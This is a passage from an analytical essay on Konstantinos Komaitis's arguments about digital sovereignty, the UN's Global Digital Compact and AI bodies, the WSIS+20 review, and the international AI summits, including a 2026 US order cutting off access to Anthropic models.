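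European officials then had to negotiate with the White House, because Anthropic could not lawfully restore their access. In late June the US government let more than 100 US-based companies and federal agencies use Mythos again (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and in return Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release. Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

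Komaitis was right about the tool and the legal route, but he had expected the United States to tighten access gradually, and this order took effect within hours. The order also doesn't show Washington using AI to coerce its allies, since the stated worry was hackers and Americans lost access too. Still, a hospital in Lyon that relied on Fable would have been cut off regardless of the motive.

The timing gives his theory some support. The European Commission presented its Technological Sovereignty Package on 3 June, nine days before the order. *Europe 2031*, a scenario by a group of AI researchers, described a similar cut-off in 2029, and the real one came within days of its publication, according to Tech Policy Press (2026). So some Europeans were preparing for a withdrawal of access before it happened. Their actions since June are harder to call anticipatory.

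### Rules for the powerful

Komaitis reasons that because restraint was always voluntary, someone has to make it compulsory. His main proposal is layered sovereignty, in which technical bodies would keep their autonomy over protocols but work within political and legal limits. Powerful states would accept formal limits on using infrastructure, law and companies for unilateral ends. He compares this to international trade law, in which states stay sovereign but agree to act predictably.

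Komaitis also sets out three principles. The first is diffusion of control, meaning that no single actor should hold the infrastructure, the legal jurisdiction, the dominant platforms and the influence over standards all at once. The second is that duties should grow with influence, so a state that benefits most from global infrastructure would also have to subject itself to shared rules. The third is predictability. He wants the powerful to follow rules that others know in advance, because he considers uncertainty a greater threat than exclusion.

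Under these ideas, the June order might have required published criteria, some notice and a way for foreign customers to appeal, which resembles what Anthropic asked for. But trade agreements let states set aside their commitments in order to protect essential security interests, and the Commerce Department acted on that ground. Washington is unlikely to sign a treaty without such an exception, and the exception might have allowed the order anyway.

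Other countries can spread control without American consent by building or buying alternatives. But Komaitis says national clouds and home-grown models are also making the network more territorial. The interoperability he demanded in April could resolve this conflict. Ten national clouds would spread power whether or not they were compatible, but they would divide users unless they followed common standards.

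### Has the multistakeholder model run out?

Komaitis concludes that multistakeholder governance is no longer enough. He expects its institutions to survive as "guilds serving larger power systems", while the real decisions move to security councils, trade talks and boardrooms.

Klimburg had defended the model in late 2024, in reply to Mueller, who wants to drop the word. In CircleID's *The Internet’s Two Bodies* he argues that its legitimacy comes from the sheer number of actors that the internet needs, and that people have redefined the model many times without abandoning it. He also thinks the Tunis bargain of 2005, which left public policy to governments and technical work to non-state bodies, has held. Panellists at the 2025 Internet Governance Forum were similarly positive about WSIS, crediting it with anchoring multistakeholder participation, according to Digital Watch's *WSIS+20 review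 highlights gaps in digital access and skills* (2025). (ICANN co-hosted that session, so one would not expect a hostile verdict.)

The two positions are closer than they sound. An export ban is public policy, so Klimburg's bargain never gave a multistakeholder body any say over it. The technical half of the bargain still works, and Komaitis wants to preserve it. Klimburg also concedes that the internet's institutions rely on liberal democracies to protect them. He calls this a "Faustian bargain", and it is close to Komaitis's point about a hidden sovereign. The defence is convincing for domain names and addresses, but it offers less for AI because no established non-state body has a comparable technical job that governments have agreed to leave alone.

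### Many rulebooks for AI

Komaitis was worried about fragmentation well before these essays. The uncoordinated "regulatory camps" he saw in 2023 included countries drafting AI laws, countries relying on old ones, and Cuba and Russia, which had banned tools such as ChatGPT. The G20, the BRICS group of emerging economies and the Council of Europe also had their own projects. He saw one hopeful sign in President Biden's executive order on AI, which he took as evidence that the United States wanted to work with its allies.

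That hope didn't last. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and by that summer governments that had once competed to set standards were trying to ease them. *Governments Want to Ease AI Regulation for Innovation, But Do Citizens Agree?* (Helberger, Morosoli and colleagues, 2025) reported from a six-country survey that citizens did not favour unchecked AI innovation. The Trump administration then changed direction in June 2026, when it set up a framework for assessing advanced models (Riso, 2026, *Who benefits from AI depends on how it is governed*) and restricted Anthropic's advanced models.

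Britain was still undecided in October. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". According to *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026), he argued that copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the country.

The camps of 2023 have not merged, though some have moved. But different AI laws don't do the same damage as different root lists, because two countries can regulate chatbots differently without any technical failure. Companies do face higher costs, and may look for the weakest rules. Sudden changes in the country that hosts the leading developers matter more, since they affect users everywhere.

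Komaitis seems to have become more accepting of differences between national laws. In October 2026, he asked for common testing standards but not common laws, so that each government could decide for itself using shared evidence.

### Deciding, building and keeping

He now defines digital sovereignty this way too. It requires the capacity to determine how AI is used within a country's own laws, economy and society, to understand the benefits and harms, and to choose which risks to accept. He says it should not be "all about" self-sufficiency or building every component at home.

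The Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body, defines sovereignty similarly in *Cooperative Digital Sovereignty and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It doubts that many countries could become self-sufficient in every layer of AI, or that they should want to. Greens/EFA's *European Technology Sovereignty Declaration for open, competitive and resilient digital infrastructure* (2026), by contrast, includes in sovereignty the ability to build systems and to choose among "home-grown sources".

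The June order is a hard test for Komaitis's version. Britain has one of the best-known AI institutes, which had helped to test Fable's safeguards before launch, yet British users lost the model at the same time as everyone else. A country with the expertise to judge a model can still lose access to it. To avoid that, it needs a second supplier, an open-weight model on its own machines, or a binding promise from the US government. DCO's definition covers this better, because it includes avoiding lock-in and the coercive use of dependencies. Komaitis's April essay stresses exit and public alternatives, which supply much of what his October definition leaves out.

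In a February essay, Komaitis described European digital sovereignty as risk management, a sensible response to dependence on even a friendly power. Later in the essay, he called Europe's rights-based regulations "a geopolitical grab for leverage". Both can be true, since a large market can protect itself and also use its rules to influence foreign companies.

He also observed that states now draw digital borders less with firewalls than with tools such as procurement rules. The European Union's June package, for example, was due to include the EU's first formal definition of digital sovereignty, which Rudolph (2026), in *Europe must address the ‘digital sovereignty triad’*, expected to shape public purchasing in all 27 member states. But buying from European companies may not make governments much more independent. Kaltheuner and Saari argue that even when European AI companies succeed,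 much of the value flows to American AI labs and cloud providers. DeepL, for example, is a German AI company that partners with Amazon's cloud business.

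## What does he make of the UN's AI bodies and the AI summits?

Countries that depend on American AI can try to agree on common rules as well as look for other suppliers. The UN General Assembly is the only place where nearly all of them have a vote. Komaitis has spent years urging the UN not to leave digital policy to governments alone. His main target was the Global Digital Compact (GDC), a non-binding agreement on digital policy that the Assembly adopted in September 2024. It covers connectivity, human rights and data, and it called for two UN bodies on AI.

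### Would governments alone break the internet?

In *Global Digital Compact*, a written submission to the UN in April 2023, Komaitis (2023) warned that letting states make all the decisions about the internet would "break it into small pieces". Because the network survives failures by having no single point of control, he thought its governance had to be just as dispersed.

The weak part of this argument is the step from network design to diplomacy. Networks could keep following the same protocols even if only governments wrote the policies. To split them, a states-only body would have to do something more specific, such as endorsing separate national root lists, and the submission doesn't say what that would be.

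After the October 2023 Internet Governance Forum (IGF) in Kyoto, Komaitis made a more modest case in *The Importance of the Internet Governance Forum*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations. He conceded that the internet's architecture makes it impossible for the UN to "take over". He now feared that the GDC would move debates about norms into closed meetings in New York. Engineers and campaigners with small budgets would then have to follow two processes, one of which would give them no vote. This argument is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on a technical failure.

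He took the same message to the negotiators in early 2024. *First Statement of Konstantinos Komaitis to the United Nations* (Komaitis, 2024) lists collaborations that already worked, including a scheme through which network operators fix common security problems in how data is routed. It asks states to work with such groups rather than replace them. *Second Statement of Konstantinos Komaitis to the United Nations* (Komaitis, 2024), made two weeks later, asks states to commit to a single, open and interoperable internet, find money to connect people who are still offline, and protect the IGF. It also asks them to accept that connectivity, data and "emerging technologies", the closest either statement comes to mentioning AI, need input from outside government.

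### "Weak and vague"

The negotiations confirmed his low expectations. In *A brave new reality after the UN's Global Digital Compact*, Komaitis (2024) recalls that speakers from outside government had two minutes each before the organisers cut them off, and that one session was closed while people were still waiting to speak. He partly blames holding the talks in New York, where a campaign group needs a member state as a partner just to hold an event. UN bodies in Geneva generally accept statements from civil society.

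He also thought the UN should have waited for the twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), due in 2025, which would cover much of the same ground. He thought China had gained from the process. China coordinated its positions with the G77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, and used the talks to promote state-led governance. He admits the final text did not adopt China's model.

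A week later he told Hendrix (2024), in *Reactions to the Adoption of the UN Global Digital Compact*, that the text was "weak and vague", including on human rights, although his earlier article had called its human rights section significant progress. His more lasting worry, in the same comment to Hendrix, was that the GDC authorised new "processes and organs" that would all be inside the UN.

The GDC included some of what he asked for. Payne and McDonald (2026) note in *Twenty Years On*, their assessment of the later WSIS review, that it contains a commitment to avoid internet fragmentation. Jan Rydzak of the World Benchmarking Alliance told Hendrix that governments had also made a new pledge to refrain from internet shutdowns. The UN dropped a 2023 plan for a Digital Cooperation Forum to coordinate the existing forums after it failed to win support from states or the internet community.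 But the request for a technology office under the Secretary-General survived, which Komaitis called "centralization at its best". He was right about the institutions, since even a vague text can create offices and annual meetings that outlast the argument over its wording.

### Who benefits from leaving things alone?

In July 2024, 39 prominent technologists sent the UN a letter expressing much the same fears about centralisation. The Global Digital Justice Forum, which wanted the GDC to curb the power of large technology companies, dismissed the letter as "needless alarmism", according to Bot Populi (2024). Nandini Chami, of the Indian organisation IT for Change, said that loosely run multistakeholder governance had let those companies capture rule-making forums. Roberto Bissio, who coordinates Social Watch in Uruguay, said that to protect children, the United States bans chocolate eggs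 with toys inside, while companies launch AI services worldwide without any comparable control.

The Forum was answering the letter, but its criticism also applies to Komaitis. He agrees with a good deal of it, since he thinks companies captured much of the open internet, but he and the Forum differ over the remedy. Bissio's example supports Komaitis a little, because the United States banned the eggs under its own law without needing a UN compact. But Bissio also says that governments face threats of lawsuits when they try to restrain technology companies. A small country in that position might well find an agreed UN text useful, even if it isn't binding.

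Vint Cerf signed the letter, but in August, as chair of the IGF's Leadership Panel, he endorsed the third revised draft and its main proposals on internet governance, which suggests that either the draft had improved or the letter had overstated the danger.

Alison Gillwald, who runs Research ICT Africa, is harder for Komaitis to answer because she shares his low opinion of the text. She told Hendrix that it had lost much of its language on equity and on funding beyond AI, but she still called it "our only hope" of mobilising the cooperation needed to reduce digital inequality. The forums Komaitis prefers are more open, but they have no money to build networks in poor countries.

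### Forty scientists and a two-day meeting

The General Assembly set up the two AI bodies by consensus on 26 August 2025. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members, whom the Secretary-General chose from more than 2,600 applicants, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. They serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality. The consensus had ended by February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the members by a recorded vote of 117 to two, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* (2026). In March the members elected the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs.

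The Panel reviews existing research on AI's opportunities and risks, excluding military uses, and reports every year. It does not recommend policies. A health minister who wanted to know whether chatbots give sound medical advice could look in its report for a summary of the published studies, but the Panel would not test the chatbot the ministry planned to buy. Such testing is one of the jobs Komaitis has in mind for AI safety institutes.

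The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the meeting where governments discuss the Panel's findings. Every UN member state can attend, and companies, academics, engineers and civil society can register. The co-chairs write a summary that nobody negotiates, which makes it quicker to produce but reduces its political weight, according to Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*. The group rates the Dialogue only "partly open" to civil society.

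The Panel published its first report on 1 July 2026, five days before the first full Dialogue opened in Geneva. Bengio told Kawamori (2026), in *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*, that scientists cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or through malicious users.

Komaitis has said little about the Panel. His essay on the Dialogue, which came out the day before the Panel's report, doesn't mention the Panel. This is surprising because he often complains that governments depend on companies for their evidence about AI, and the Panel is the UN's main attempt to give governments another source. The Panel's structure is also relevant to his fear of centralisation. The Secretary-General's technology office coordinates its secretariat, but the staff include people from two UN agencies outside New York,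 and the UN cannot review or approve the findings.

### How he would judge the Dialogue

He has written much more about the Dialogue. In *The Three Temptations Facing the UN's First Global AI Dialogue in Geneva*, Komaitis (2026) compares it to the first meeting between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, in Geneva in 1985. They reached no grand agreement, but they showed that rivals could talk before they trusted each other. Komaitis thinks governments need to do the same now, because they increasingly treat advanced models and chips as instruments of national power.

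He names three temptations for the delegates to resist. The first is to avoid security because it is awkward, which would move the important conversations elsewhere. The second is to talk only about security, which would reduce cooperation to bargaining between blocs. The third is to treat poorer countries as territory for the United States and China to compete over, when many of those countries want to know where they will get computing power and whether models will work in their languages. He wants different national systems to stay compatible enough for trade and joint research, but he does not expect one set of AI rules for the world.

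More than 3,000 people came, with delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). The summary repeatedly mentions the gap between rich and poor countries, and the need for poorer ones to develop and govern AI as well as use it. The meeting therefore did fairly well on the third temptation.

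Military AI and domestic surveillance were largely missing from the discussions at the UN Global Dialogue, according to the Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The Initiative, which brings together companies, campaigners, investors and academics, adds that speakers seldom made clear who was responsible for the harms they described.

Komaitis's measure of success was whether governments "remain willing to engage one another". A meeting with 163 delegations meets that standard easily, perhaps too easily, because attending requires very little of a government. He had apparently hoped for more at first. According to DFRLab's summary of his March article, the Dialogue would determine whether the principles from India's AI summit became "enforceable global standards". The Dialogue has no power to enforce anything, so the lower standard he set in June was fairer.

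### What he asked of the WSIS review

WSIS, the older UN process, gave Komaitis a chance to limit what the GDC had started. He had attended its Tunis summit in 2005 and thought much better of it than of the GDC. In June, Komaitis (2025) said in *Konstantinos Komaitis' statement to the UN Informal Interactive WSIS stakeholder consultation* that the GDC was made "primarily by states and for states", and asked the UN to anchor the GDC's implementation in the IGF's community.

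A month later, in *'The multistakeholder model is the engine that powers the internet'*, Komaitis (2025) told governments to keep paragraph 34 of the Tunis Agenda, which contains the shared definition of internet governance, and to make the IGF permanent and fund it. He also discussed "enhanced cooperation", a vague phrase from Tunis about governments carrying out their policy roles on an equal footing. Some states read it as a call for a forum of their own. Komaitis argued that such cooperation already happens in many places, including ICANN's committee of governments and the national versions of the IGF.

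His comments on the review's first draft are more practical. Komaitis, in *WSIS+20 Consultation Input*, praised its treatment of human rights but found no firm plan for financing, no clear division of labour between WSIS, the GDC and the IGF, and no reliable way for IGF discussions to reach the people who take decisions. The final outcome, which the General Assembly adopted on 17 December 2025, met his requests unevenly:

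| What he asked for | What governments agreed |
|---|---|
| A financing task force that includes development banks, companies and civil society, plus binding commitments with amounts and dates | An internal UN task force to assess gaps and recommend actions |
| A chart showing which UN process does which job | A call to avoid duplication |
| A permanent, funded IGF that feeds into policy | A permanent IGF, a call for stable funding and a new track for governments |
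| Practical tools against fragmentation, such as limits on excessive data localisation | A general commitment, largely repeated from the GDC |
| Public dashboards, deadlines and independent evaluation | A request that UN agencies draw up targets, metrics and roadmaps |

Komaitis's biggest disappointment was over funding. Payne and McDonald report that the result left many others dissatisfied too, especially in the G77. A late draft of the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), dated four days before adoption, mentioned blended finance and universal service funds, both of which Komaitis had recommended. (Universal service funds typically collect a levy from telecoms companies and spend it on connecting unprofitable areas.) But the draft's financing paragraphs named no amounts.

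The overlap he complained about continued after the review. In mid-2026 it was still unclear how the WSIS follow-up, the GDC and the AI Dialogue would coordinate, according to DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment April to June 2026* (2026).

### Where does AI fit?

Komaitis's texts for the WSIS review contain almost nothing about the UN's AI bodies or the AI summits. The July statement does not mention AI, and the comments on the draft mention it once, to welcome research hubs for poorer countries. His June request to anchor the GDC's implementation in the IGF's community would have tied the AI bodies to that community too, since they are part of the implementation, though he didn't spell this out. His 2026 essay on the Dialogue does not mention the IGF.

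In *As the UN Launches its Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Pielemeier, Hickok and Kakkar (2026) explicitly call for the Dialogue to build on the IGF and its national and regional forums. For example, if a national forum in Ghana already brought together officials, companies and campaigners, it could discuss AI in schools and send its conclusions to the Dialogue, so Ghana would not need a separate AI forum. This fits Komaitis's general view that the UN should use its existing processes. It would also reduce the overlap, at least for organisations that cannot afford to attend everything.

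### Did the UN swallow the IGF?

Supporters of the multistakeholder model mostly welcomed the permanent IGF. In *WSIS+20 Reaffirms Multistakeholder Governance and a Lasting IGF* (2025), the Internet Society, Komaitis's former employer, treated it as proof that a year of campaigning had succeeded. Milton Mueller's Internet Governance Project had instead called for an end to WSIS, so that the IGF could leave the UN and stand alongside ICANN as an independent institution. In *WSIS+20 the UN swallows the IGF* (2025), the group objects that the forum is now an official function of the UN bureaucracy, with its secretariat under the Department of Economic and Social Affairs.

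"Swallows" is a bit strong. The IGF has been a UN forum, convened by the Secretary-General, from the start, and Komaitis stressed in 2023 that this made it as legitimate as the GDC. Now it no longer needs governments to renew its mandate, and the UN has promised it staff and resources under its normal budget procedures.

That promise also carries a risk, because in January 2026 the United States withdrew from 66 international organisations, including the department that runs the IGF. Payne and McDonald expect this to affect funding. But an independent IGF would have had to find its own donors, most likely the large technology companies whose influence already worries its critics.

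The new governmental track is a better test of Mueller's fear. Some states in the G77 wanted a separate, governments-only forum. Under the compromise, governments will talk to one another inside the IGF and then discuss their positions with everyone else. The Internet Governance Project calls this "not a bad idea, if it works as intended". It also resembles the structured space Komaitis asked for, where governments could discuss policy with input from others. If ministers arrive with positions they won't change, the later discussion will be a formality.

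The deeper complaint from Mueller's group is that the outcome reaffirms the Tunis definition, including the phrase "in their respective roles", although non-state bodies have long made policy on matters such as domain names. Komaitis defends paragraph 34 because it includes everyone, but he says little about that phrase. Mueller has read the text more carefully here, and governments that want more control can quote it too.

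### Paris and the Olympics

Host governments organise the AI summits outside the UN. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in 2023, and Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed. Writing as the Paris summit closed, in DFRLab's *At the AI Action Summit, bragging rights for hosts* (2025), Komaitis said civil society groups had found it extremely difficult to get tickets, although the French had promised inclusion. Governments met behind closed doors on the second day and wrote the communiqué without anyone else's input. The United States and Britain then declined to sign it.

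He compares hosting a summit to hosting the Olympics, which rarely pays for itself but brings prestige. He claims that these summits are not designed "to produce anything of value", and asks for a new process with concrete results that all participants support.

His complaint about access has support from Amnesty International (2025), which criticised civil society's place in the main programme as the summit opened. But the summit statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) lists civil society and researchers among participants from over 100 countries, and the Paris Peace Forum (2025) brought 50 "AI for good" projects. These accounts are compatible, since a group can show a project in the exhibition hall and have no part in the communiqué. Pielemeier and colleagues say that Paris had broader civil society participation than Bletchley or Seoul, though mostly from Europe and America.

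The claim about the summits' value is too strong. At Seoul in 2024, governments agreed to link their AI safety institutes in an international network, and Komaitis built his October 2026 proposal around those institutes. The Paris summit launched Current AI, a fund for AI in the public interest. Access Now welcomed the fund in *AI Action Summit*, though it regretted that the summit had neglected human rights. The Olympic comparison explains why a country would want to host a summit, but not what other governments get from attending.

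### What New Delhi produced

India's summit, in February 2026, was the first in the series open to people without an invitation. It ended with a declaration on sharing AI's benefits that 88 countries and international organisations initially endorsed. New Kerala's *88 Nations Unite at AI Summit, Sign New Delhi Declaration* (2026) also lists the launch of a "global AI commons". Nolan's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) puts the accompanying financial boost at $200 billion.

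The money is valuable to India, but it isn't governance, and companies might have invested much of it anyway. The declaration is voluntary. 9DASHLINE's *India’s AI summit contradictions could undermine its credibility* notes that it has no enforcement mechanism and that critics see it as an endorsement of self-regulation by large technology companies. The United States, which had refused to sign in Paris, endorsed it. According to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), this suggests that the country may accept voluntary cooperation while still opposing formal global governance of AI. The article also says the agenda moved from safety towards spreading the technology, which may have made the text easier to sign.

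Komaitis's criticism of participation at the Paris summit also applied to New Delhi. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* reports that Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, praised the summit's openness but observed that civil society was excluded from the main discussions on the day the technology executives appeared. New Delhi therefore refutes his claim that summits produce nothing, but supports his narrower complaint that they do little to settle how to govern AI or who gets to decide.

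Two months before the New Delhi summit, Komaitis co-wrote a more hopeful report, *Shaping the Road to the AI Impact Summit in India* (Komaitis and Hickok, 2025). Most of it relays the discussion at a workshop that the two writers' organisations and an Indian university centre held in Geneva on 8 December. Participants said that AI governance lacks the decades of practice behind internet governance, and that governments without computing power or experts struggle to participate meaningfully. The report also calls summits "crucial agenda-setting spaces", but does not make clear whether this was the participants' view or the writers'.

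In the conclusion, which more plainly gives their own view, Komaitis and Elonnai Hickok, of the Global Network Initiative, say that the chance to build a fairer global order for AI has "never been more within reach". This is much more hopeful than Komaitis's verdict on Paris, and the report offers little evidence for the change. The workshop was an official preparatory event for the Indian summit, which may have encouraged a friendlier tone. But he had asked after Paris for someone to redesign the summits, and he could believe they had wasted their opportunities while still wanting the next host to do better.

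Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. According to the Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship*, Swiss officials are considering how to make the summit series last without duplicating other processes. They want to use lessons from digital governance to involve more people from outside government, particularly from poorer countries. Komaitis would probably welcome these aims, but persuading the hosts to let those people help write the communiqué will be harder.
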